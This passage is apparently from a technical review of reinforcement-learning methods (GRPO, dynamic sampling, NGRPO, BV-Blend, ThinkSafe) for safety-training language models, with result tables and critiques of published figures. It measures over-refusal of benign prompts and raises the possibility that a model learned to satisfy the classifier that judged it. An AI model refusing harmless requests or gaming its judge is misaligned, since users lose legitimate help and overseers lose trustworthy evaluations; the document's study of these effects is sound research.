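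The asymmetry seems to arise because the averages include zero advantages from tied groups. At a pass rate of 1% and with groups of eight, most wrong responses are in tied groups, so removing those groups makes the average advantage for wrong responses about 15 times larger in magnitude. Correct responses to such a prompt are nearly always in mixed groups already, so their average hardly changes. Dynamic sampling gives the optimizer more mixed groups but doesn't change the advantages within them. If one response in eight is safe, it still gets +2.65 and each unsafe one gets −0.38.

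### The cost of finding mixed groups

The number of responses needed for one mixed group is G divided by the mixed-group probability given earlier. With G = 8 and a safe rate of 99%, that is 8/0.077, or about 104 responses. The next table also gives the number of responses needed to fill half of a 256-prompt batch with mixed harmful groups.

| Safe rate on harmful prompts | Responses per mixed group | Responses for 128 mixed groups |
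|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 1,030 |
| 90% | 14 | 1,800 |
| 95% | 24 | 3,040 |
| 99% | 104 | 13,300 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 128,000 |

Larger groups don't reduce the number of responses needed to get a mixed group. At a safe rate of 99%, that number is about 108 with G = 16 and 135 with G = 64.

*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because a few very long responses usually determine how long generation takes. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* measured more than 25% additional computing time per step. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports three to nine times more responses per batch. Some of this extra sampling was avoidable, because the trainer threw away usable groups once the batch was full, so the developers saved those groups for the next batch.

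Safety training may take somewhat less compute than these counts imply. The groups that tie because every response is safe often consist of short refusals, which take less time to generate than long mathematical solutions. This difference shrinks if the model reasons at length before refusing.

### Predicting which prompts will be useful

Predictive selection avoids most of this computation by estimating pass rates from earlier results, before the model generates anything. The simplest version, which Liu, Qian and colleagues used for tool calling, skips a prompt if all its responses were correct in each of the last k passes through the data. Setting k to 1 or 2 was enough because, for most of training, a prompt whose responses were all correct in one pass had a more than 80% chance of the same result in the next pass for single requests, and more than 90% for longer conversations.

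Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEEPS*, use a more elaborate procedure:

1. The trainer draws more candidate prompts than it needs.
2. It divides them into proven prompts, whose latest group was mixed, and uncertain prompts, which are new or whose latest group tied.
3. It samples proven prompts with a weight of a(1 − a), where a is the latest observed pass rate. This favors prompts near 50%.
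4. It estimates the pass rate of each uncertain prompt from the results of similar prompts, using the model's internal representations to measure similarity. It prefers estimates near 50% and prompts it has not tried often.
5. It chooses the numbers of proven and uncertain prompts so that the expected share of mixed groups is close to a target, such as 90%.

For example, if 95% of proven prompts and 55% of uncertain ones have recently given mixed groups, the trainer reaches the 90% target by drawing one prompt in eight from the uncertain ones.

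The researchers compared the method with plain GRPO, dynamic sampling and two earlier predictive methods, MoPPS and DPS. MoPPS favors prompts of intermediate predicted difficulty, and DPS models how success on each prompt changes. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 1.5B model: score | Responses | Hours | 7B model: score | Responses | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
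| GRPO | 37.0 | 573,000 | 6.8 | 45.2 | 369,000 | 12.1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 38.0 | 1,260,000 | 10.4 | 45.6 | 768,000 | 16.4 |
| MoPPS | 38.0 | 573,000 | 7.0 | 45.8 | 369,000 | 12.7 |
| DPS | 38.2 | 573,000 | 7.0 | 45.8 | 369,000 | 12.7 |
| LEEPS | 39.2 | 573,000 | 6.8 | 47.5 | 369,000 | 12.1 |

Dynamic sampling more than doubled the number of responses but improved on GRPO by at most one point. The predictive methods did at least as well without the extra responses.

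The preference for pass rates near 50% suits safety less well. A harmful prompt with seven safe responses out of eight gets a weight of 0.11, compared with 0.25 for one with four, so the trainer chooses it less than half as often. Yet the one unsafe response is the kind of occasional lapse that a developer wants to correct. If the model answers every request in a family of similar ones unsafely every time, the estimate for each is zero, and LEEPS gives them the lowest priority. Dynamic sampling has no such preference among mixed groups, and Liang and colleagues found that it kept a smaller share of medium-difficulty prompts, which they consider a disadvantage.

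### What counts as a pass when there are two scores

On math problems, a response passes if its answer is correct. When safety and helpfulness are scored separately, a developer can define a pass by either score or by both. The developer can also skip the pass rate and test whether the combined reward varies within the group.

In one example, a harmful prompt produces seven bare refusals and one set of full instructions. Each refusal scores 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and the instructions score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness. The table also includes a benign prompt that produces four helpful answers, which score 1 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, and four refusals, which score 1 and 0.

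| Test | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7 of 8 pass: kept | 8 of 8 pass: dropped |
| Helpfulness of at least 0.5 | 1 of 8 passes: kept | 4 of 8 pass: kept |
| Safe and helpful | 0 of 8 pass: dropped | 4 of 8 pass: kept |
| Sum s + h varies | All equal 1: dropped | Kept |
| Sum 2s + h varies | Kept | Kept |
| Product s·h varies | All equal 0: dropped | Kept |

A filter based on safety alone drops the benign prompt, even though the model refuses it half the time and GRPO could reduce those refusals. A filter that requires both safety and helpfulness drops the harmful prompt, even though a safety reward could correct the unsafe answer.

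The filter should test the same reward that the developer trains on. If that reward is 2s + h, the filter should test whether 2s + h varies across the responses to a prompt. If the developer scores responses to harmful prompts for safety and responses to benign prompts for helpfulness, each kind of prompt needs its own test. With decimal scores, the filter should treat near-ties as ties.

Filtering on the combined reward can also keep prompts from which the model no longer learns anything about safety. In one GRPO experiment, Kim and Kumar rewarded both unsafe exploration in the reasoning and a safe final answer. Answer safety soon stopped improving, but the reasoning kept becoming more harmful, well beyond what the method needed. They found that the reasoning reward then dominated training and made over-refusal worse, because harmful and benign prompts shared the same KL budget. A filter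 on answer safety would have dropped these groups, but a filter on the combined reward would have kept them because the reasoning scores still varied.

### The prompt mix and the KL term

Filtering out tied groups shifts the batch toward benign prompts as the model gets safer. In the earlier example, with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts and a 95% safe rate, only a quarter of the untied groups are harmful. An unfiltered batch of 256 prompts contains 128 harmful groups, most of them tied. Dynamic sampling replaces the tied groups, so the batch has about 192 benign groups and 64 harmful ones.

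This doesn't change the balance between the two reward signals. Both batches have three benign groups with a signal for every harmful one, because the tied groups contributed nothing. To restore an even split, a developer can fill separate quotas of harmful and benign groups, with the overhead shown in the earlier table.

An offline filter changes the mix of harmful and benign prompts for the whole run. If it removes 700 of 1,000 harmful prompts because the model already answers them safely, and none of 1,000 benign prompts, the harmful share of the training set falls from 50% to 23%.

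Filtering changes the effect of the KL term, which also applies to tied groups. In the example, harmful prompts make up half of the plain batch but only a quarter of the filtered one, so the KL term applies to fewer of them. This helps if the reference model answered the dropped prompts unsafely, because the KL term no longer pulls the model toward those answers. But if the reference model refused them, filtering removes a term that helped preserve those refusals while the model trained on other prompts.

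Dropping tied benign groups would also exclude them from the extra KL term that Chen and colleagues add on benign prompts. A developer can avoid this by still applying the KL term to the dropped groups, since the model has already generated the responses. *DAPO* doesn't have this problem because it uses no KL term.

### Later regressions and prompts the model always fails

A model that reliably refuses a prompt at the start of training may begin to comply after many updates on benign prompts. Dynamic sampling can detect this change if the prompt stays in the pool and the trainer draws it again, but an offline filter can't if it has already removed the prompt.

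Predictive methods detect a regression only if they return to prompts they have skipped. LEEPS keeps tied prompts among its candidates because they may become useful later. Liu, Qian and colleagues describe skipping as temporary, but their formula builds each new training set from the previous one, so a prompt that drops out never comes back. In safety training, developers should retest skipped harmful prompts at regular intervals.

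Their rule has one advantage for safety, since it skips only prompts the model has solved. Dynamic sampling discards all-unsafe groups as well as all-safe ones. If half of the groups are entirely unsafe, as Chen and colleagues found under plain GRPO, it replaces them all with prompts on which the model already gives some safe responses. Training can then look efficient without changing the model's worst behavior.

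Generating more responses to hard prompts can keep those prompts from being filtered out. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes DAPO for generating the same number of responses to every prompt, because the responses to a hard prompt are then likely to all get the same reward, which causes the prompt to be dropped. Its method generates more responses to harder prompts. But if the model never answers a harmful request safely, more samples won't help, and the training signal has to come from another source.

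### Pass-rate filters in safety training

Few open safety recipes describe a pass-rate filter. The clearest example is the Qwen3Guard experiment described earlier, which kept a harmful prompt only if one to seven of its eight responses were safe. The team did not test the filter separately.

Latif and colleagues also used the model's responses to choose prompts for their 1,000-prompt run. VibeThinker-3B answered each of 1,067 harmful requests once, and a judge labeled the request unsafe if the answer scored 3 or more on a five-point harmfulness scale. The researchers wanted 400 requests labeled unsafe and 400 labeled safe, but found only 217 unsafe ones. They used all 217, along with 583 labeled safe and 200 benign instructions. The run did not clearly improve safety.

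This selection may have been weak for two reasons. A single answer is a poor estimate of the pass rate, since a request that the model answers unsafely one time in five gets a safe label 80% of the time. The model also gave those answers without the safety instructions it later received in training. With the instructions, it may have answered many of the 217 requests safely every time. A filter needs to sample responses under the same conditions as training, including the system prompt.

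Other recipes choose prompts by source. *RAPO* (2026), a method for making models reason about risk, takes 300 harmful prompts from a collection of jailbreaks and 100 from a set of direct requests. Kim and colleagues generated attacks against their own model, which should raise the share of mixed groups without the need to measure pass rates.

No published experiment seems to train the same safety model with and without a pass-rate filter on prompts. The case for such filters in safety training therefore relies on mixed results from training on math problems and on the fact that when all responses in a group receive the same reward, their advantages are zero.

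### Keeping the most informative responses

Chen and colleagues filter the responses within each group instead of the prompts. After computing the advantages, their method

1. sorts the responses from the highest advantage to the lowest,
2. pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on,
3. measures the gap in advantage within each pair, and
4. keeps the pairs with the largest gaps for the update.

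Suppose eight responses have safety scores of 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.2. If the highest is paired with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, the gaps in advantage are 3.06, 2.18, 1.31 and 0.44. Keeping 75% of the pairs removes only the responses that scored 0.6 and 0.5, which had the least influence on the update.

The filter can't create a signal in a tied group because all the gaps there are zero. Like any test on normalized advantages, it also fails to detect near-ties.

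The researchers tested keeping 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pairs on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Keeping 75% gave the best safety and reasoning on all three. Keeping 25% generally gave worse results than no filtering, probably because it discards useful comparisons. For example, with pass-or-fail rewards and four safe responses out of eight, all four pairs have the same gap of 2, so keeping only one discards three that are just as informative.

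Separate runs on Qwen3-8B compared training with and without the filter, which kept 75% of the pairs:

| Method | Average safety error | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 15.52% | 2.0% |
| GRPO with the filter | 5.16% | 10.2% |
| Full method without the filter | 5.42% | 1.4% |
| Full method | 1.88% | 1.2% |

Adding the filter to plain GRPO cut the average safety error by two-thirds but raised refusals of benign prompts fivefold. In the full method, which also includes the category-aware reward, the extra KL term and written examples of safe responses, the filter lowered safety error without increasing refusals.

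These effects are surprisingly large for a filter that removes the quarter of responses with the smallest gaps, since Chen and colleagues argue that responses with advantages near zero contribute little to the update. The full method's share of safe responses to harmful prompts was almost the same with the filter (50.6%) as without it (50.5%). Part of the gain may come from the KL term and the entropy bonus, which applied only to the responses the filter kept and had unusually high coefficients of 1.0. Repeated runs with ordinary coefficients would show how much of the gain comes from the filter itself.

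## Adding a learning signal to groups with identical rewards

Filters save computing time on tied groups but don't change how the model answers those prompts. To change its answers, a developer has to add something to the group. Some methods add only a number, such as an imaginary reward or an average from earlier batches. Others add a response that the model didn't produce on its own. The difference matters most when the model always answers a harmful prompt unsafely, because a number can mark the sampled answers as bad but doesn't give the model an example of a good one.

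### Artificial rewards

Suppose all eight responses to a prompt earn a reward of 1. If the trainer adds an imaginary ninth reward of 0 before computing the advantages, the mean becomes 0.89 and the standard deviation 0.31. Each real response then gets an advantage of +0.35 instead of 0. The ninth reward has no text attached, so its negative advantage doesn't make any response less likely.

If all eight responses are safe and useful, the ninth reward correctly reinforces them. But if the reward measures only safety, eight refusals of a harmless question can also earn 1 each, for example when the question was mislabeled as harmful. Plain GRPO would get no learning signal from this group. With the ninth reward, training reinforces every refusal almost as strongly as it reinforces a safe response in a group with one unsafe answer (an advantage of +0.38).

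*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse by adding an imaginary response with the highest possible reward. In a group of eight failures, each response then gets an advantage of −0.35. This can help with all-unsafe groups and, if the reward measures helpfulness, with benign prompts that the model always refuses. Groups in which every response already has the maximum reward still get no learning signal.

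The imaginary response also changes mixed groups. If one response in eight is safe, its advantage falls from +2.65 to +1.87, and each unsafe response's advantage falls from −0.38 to −0.53. The advantages now sum to less than zero, which encourages exploration but can destabilize training. NGRPO therefore clips negative updates more tightly (0.16) than positive ones (0.24). Nan and colleagues also show that training can collapse when every wrong answer gets a fixed advantage of −1 and every right answer gets +0.1.

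In safety training, NGRPO can penalize good refusals if the judge gives decimal scores. Suppose eight good refusals each score 0.97 and the maximum is 1. With the imaginary response added, each refusal gets an advantage of −0.35. Eight responses with a score of 0 would get the same advantage, because GRPO's normalization removes the size of the gap to the maximum. A developer can prevent this by rounding high scores up to 1.

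### Why equal advantages teach so little

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely. As a result, the gradient averages to zero over everything the current model might write. Let p again be the pass rate, and u and v the average gradients of passing and failing responses. Then

p·u + (1−p)·v = 0

When all eight responses fail, NGRPO's average update is −0.35·v, which by this equation equals

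0.35 · p/(1−p) · u

The update favors safe responses, but only in proportion to how often the model already produces them. At a safe rate of 1%, all-unsafe groups would add about 13% to the average push that plain GRPO gets from its rare mixed groups. At a safe rate of zero, the average update is zero. Any single update makes the eight sampled answers less likely and others more likely, but those others are unsafe too. (This calculation leaves out clipping and the averaging over response length.)

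The same argument applies in reverse to an imaginary zero reward. If the model always passes, giving all its responses the same positive advantage has no effect on average and only reinforces the responses it happened to sample.

In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested imaginary zeros on about 4,300 mathematics problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following. The last two rows show methods that add wrong solutions instead of imaginary rewards.

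| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two imaginary zeros | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Three imaginary zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Correct solutions with the final answer replaced | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Wrong solutions written by the model | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Adding imaginary zeros helped the smaller model somewhat, but the larger model did worse than with plain GRPO at every number of zeros tested. More zeros produce larger advantages, but scores did not rise as the advantages grew. Yang and colleagues conclude that larger advantages can't replace information about which responses are better.

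NGRPO did better in mathematics. On AIME 2025, it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 10.0% with GRPO to 10.9%. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 60.0% of the problems instead of 53.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

That gain did not carry over to safety. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with NGRPO, the average safety error was 16.09%, compared with 15.52% for plain GRPO. Harmful responses fell slightly on HarmBench, from 27.7% to 27.1%, and rose on WildJailbreak, from 30.1% to 32.3%. The algebra predicts little or no gain for prompts that the model nearly always answers unsafely. If the run used decimal scores from the paper's reward model, NGRPO may also have penalized good refusals.

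### Advantages based on entropy

*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le et al., 2026) proposes RL-ZVP, which gives groups with identical rewards an advantage that varies from token to token. The sign of the advantage depends on whether all the responses passed or all failed, and its size depends on the model's entropy at each token, a measure of how uncertain the model was about which token to write. Mixed groups keep their ordinary GRPO advantages.

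In principle, the method covers all three kinds of tie. But entropy contains no information about safety, so the sign comes entirely from the reward. If refusals of a harmless question all score as safe, they would still count as successes. Varying the weight by token also doesn't prevent the cancellation if the weight depends only on the text before the token.

The evidence from mathematics is mixed. Le and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 8.61 points over GRPO. When *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to its own GRPO setup, scores rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on text, image and video tasks. That setup used smaller models and already replayed selected prompts, which may have left less to gain.

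The same comparison includes LENS, which penalizes a wrong answer more when the model was more confident in it. On a harmful prompt, when every answer in the group is unsafe, this would shift probability from the most likely unsafe answer to rarer unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues attribute a similar diversification of unsafe answers to the entropy bonus.

### Baselines from past batches and other groups

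Comparing responses with earlier results, and not only with their own group, lets a trainer tell an all-safe group from an all-unsafe one. Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, sort prompts into clusters by meaning and keep a running mean μ_hist and variance σ_hist² of the rewards in each cluster. For a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the method computes

b = w·μ_hist + (1−w)·μ

s = √( w·σ_hist² + (1−w)·σ² )

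A = (r − b)/s

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is higher when the cluster's rewards vary less and the running averages are calculated from more responses.

Suppose 60% of past responses in a cluster of harmful prompts were safe, and w is 0.8. If all eight new responses are unsafe, b is 0.48 and s is 0.44, so each response gets an advantage of −1.10. If all eight are safe, each gets +0.73. The next table compares this method with the artificial rewards. In the table, scores are pass or fail, the reward is safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on benign ones, and 60% of past responses passed for both kinds of prompt.

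| What the trainer adds | Eight safe refusals, harmful prompt | Eight refusals, benign prompt | Eight unsafe answers, harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An imaginary reward of 0 | +0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| An imaginary reward of 1 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| A historical baseline | +0.73 | −1.10 | −1.10 |

The historical baseline gives the right sign in all three cases. But every response in a tied group still gets the same advantage, so the average effect still depends on how often the model does something different. A related limit, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method may offer little signal if rewards vary neither in the group nor in its cluster. This would happen with a family of harmful requests that the model always answers unsafely.

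In safety training, clustering by meaning can also group benign prompts with harmful ones. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" might share a cluster with questions about violence. If responses to harmful prompts are scored for safety and responses to benign ones for helpfulness, the cluster's running mean would mix the two kinds of score. The trainer should therefore keep separate histories for harmful and benign prompts.

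A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.7% on mathematics benchmarks with BV-Blend, compared with 45.5% with GRPO. The gain depended on the weighting, since fixing w at 0.5 lowered the average to 43.7%. BV-Blend also changes the advantages in mixed groups, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from the tied groups.

A trainer can also compare groups within the current batch. If half of all responses to harmful prompts in the batch are safe, all-safe groups get an advantage of +1 and all-unsafe groups get −1. As in the search system described earlier, these advantages would mostly reflect each prompt's difficulty, so a model would get credit for refusing requests that are easy to refuse.

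### Putting real responses into the group

The most successful method in the experiments by Yang and colleagues adds real text to the group. When the model always solves a problem, they instruct it to write two wrong solutions, which they put into the group of eight. GRPO then has specific text to discourage. This method beat plain GRPO on both Qwen3 models and, by a smaller margin, on Llama-3.1-8B.

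The quality of the wrong solutions mattered. Changing only the final answer of correct solutions also creates a difference in reward, but it did worse than plain GRPO, probably because training then penalized sound reasoning. By analogy, adding "I'm sorry" to reasoning that plans to comply would be a poor way to create a safe example.

A developer could use the same approach for each kind of tie. If all eight responses to a harmful prompt are refusals, replacing two with deliberately unsafe answers would give those two advantages of −1.73 each and the six refusals +0.58 each. This might help prevent later regressions in refusal behavior, though it requires generating harmful text. If all eight responses to a harmful prompt are unsafe, replacing one with a safe response gives it +2.65 and the others −0.38 each. If the model always refuses a benign prompt, the replacement should be a helpful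 answer.

Nan and colleagues describe LUFFY, an earlier method for mathematics that replaces one response in a group with the output of a stronger model. On the benchmarks used for BV-Blend, LUFFY averaged 50.1%, well above GRPO but slightly below BV-Blend, which needs no outside solutions.

### Training directly on safe references

Chen and colleagues keep the model's own group intact and train on a written safe response separately. They call this safe reference supervision. For a harmful prompt q with a reference response y* of T tokens, the extra objective is

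J_SRS = (1/T) · Σ log π(y*_t | q, y*_<t)

where y*_t is the reference's token at position t and y*_<t is the text before it. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The reference includes its reasoning, its final answer and the marker that ends the response. The full objective on harmful prompts is

J_h = J_GRPO + λ_SRS · J_SRS

with λ_SRS = 1. The extra term applies to every harmful prompt, whether or not its group is tied.

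The logarithm makes this effective on prompts that the model always answers unsafely, because raising a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.02% improves the objective as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. The training signal therefore doesn't depend on the model already producing safe responses. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* lists two mathematics methods, ReLIFT and RSTG, that also train on a teacher's solutions to problems the model fails, and *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) uses a teacher for groups in which every response fails.

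The safe references come from Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*. Their method, ThinkSafe, has the model write its own training data:

1. For each harmful prompt, a frozen copy of the model receives an added instruction saying that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse.
2. For each benign prompt, the frozen copy answers without any added instruction.
3. A classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, removes responses that it judges unsafe.
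4. The model trains on the remaining responses, without the added instruction.

The idea is that a model that complies with a harmful request can often still recognize the danger when told to refuse. Lee and colleagues prefer the model's own responses to a teacher's because training on them changes the model less. They prove that sampling the original model and discarding the responses the classifier rejects gives the smallest KL divergence from that model of any method that produces only accepted responses. This minimum is −log α, where α is the share of the model's responses that the classifier accepts. If α is 1%, a developer has to generate about 100 responses to get one acceptable reference. Adding the instruction to refuse raises α but also adds some divergence.

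ThinkSafe needs no reinforcement learning. On Qwen3-0.6B, it was safer than GRPO and took about one-seventh of the time, including generating the data.

### Results of the full method

Chen and colleagues combine the references with the response filter, the category-aware reward and the extra KL term on benign prompts. The table gives the average safety error for each model.

| Model | Before training | Plain GRPO | ThinkSafe | Full method |
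|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58% | 24.94% | 5.05% | 1.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57% | 15.52% | 4.50% | 1.88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73% | 24.69% | 29.46% | 16.26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.10% | 16.12% | 19.09% | 6.27% |

The full method had the lowest error on every model and refused at most 1.2% of the XSTest prompts. It also had the highest average reasoning accuracy, although on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B this was only 0.26 points above the untrained model's. Four automated attack methods on HarmBench succeeded against it 1.33% of the time on average, compared with 6.58% for ThinkSafe and 11.75% for GRPO.

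Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the references and judged the harmful responses, so the model might have learned to satisfy that classifier. But GPT-6 and human annotators gave similar results for Qwen3-8B. GPT-6 put the error at 2.10% for the full method and 5.31% for ThinkSafe, while human annotators put it at 1.94% and 4.89%. Both put GRPO's error at about 16.5%.

### How much of the gain comes from the references

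On the two Qwen3 models, ThinkSafe alone achieved about 85% of the full method's improvement over the untrained model. Comparing the full method with plain GRPO on these models therefore mostly measures the effect of good supervised data. On the DeepSeek models, however, ThinkSafe did worse than plain GRPO, and the full method did much better than either, so combining supervision with reinforcement learning seems to help.

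The comparison with plain GRPO may also overstate the method's benefit on Qwen3-4B. GRPO training raised that model's rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 8.3% to 32.0%, but halved the rate for Qwen3-8B. The paper doesn't discuss this difference, which a faulty training run on Qwen3-4B would explain.

A fairer baseline is supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, which reached 12.49% on Qwen3-8B. But the paper doesn't state which data the fine-tuning used. If it was ThinkSafe's, GRPO would have had to undo much of the gain, since ThinkSafe alone reached 4.50%. The figures themselves look doubtful. The rate of harmful responses is 23.24% on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak, and 1.89% on StrongREJECT, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of that benchmark's 313 prompts. (The paper reports using one response per prompt.)

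The ablation on Qwen3-8B tests seven combinations of the components. Five of them show the effect of the references and the filter:

| Version | Average safety error | XSTest refusals | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 5.16% | 10.2% | 24.3% |
| Filter and references | 2.36% | 14.4% | 49.7% |
| Full method without references | 4.68% | 1.6% | 50.4% |
| Full method without the filter | 5.42% | 1.4% | 50.5% |
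| Full method | 1.88% | 1.2% | 50.6% |

By these figures, the references lower the safety error by 2.8 points, whether a developer adds them to the filter alone or to all the other components. This is a useful gain, but only about a fifth of the 13.6-point difference between plain GRPO and the full method. Chen and colleagues also note that adding the references to the filter doubled the share of safe responses to harmful prompts. But the version without references reached the same share, so something else in the method can have that effect.

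Most of the improvement would then have to come from the filter. That is hard to believe, and the paper and its appendix don't explain how the filter could have so large an effect. Without the filter, the method did slightly worse than ThinkSafe, even though it trained on ThinkSafe's references and added reinforcement learning.

The ablation may not be comparable with the main results. It has no row for plain GRPO, which would have shown whether both start from the same point. With one response to each of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, every refusal rate must be a multiple of 0.4%. All the rates in the main results fit this, but four of the seven in the ablation don't, including the 10.2% for the filter alone. Averaging two runs could produce such figures, but the paper doesn't mention doing so. Two more runs would settle most of this, one of plain GRPO measured in the same way as the ablation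 and one of plain GRPO with only the references added.

Adding the references to the filter also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 10.2% to 14.4%, and only the category-aware reward and the extra KL term brought the rate down again. The model wrote every reference in response to a harmful prompt, under an instruction to refuse, so training on these references alone strengthens refusing in general. ThinkSafe used the same kind of refusals but also trained on ordinary answers to benign prompts, and Qwen3-8B then refused only 1.2% of the XSTest prompts. A developer who adds references should probably also include helpful answers to benign prompts, especially those the model always refuses.
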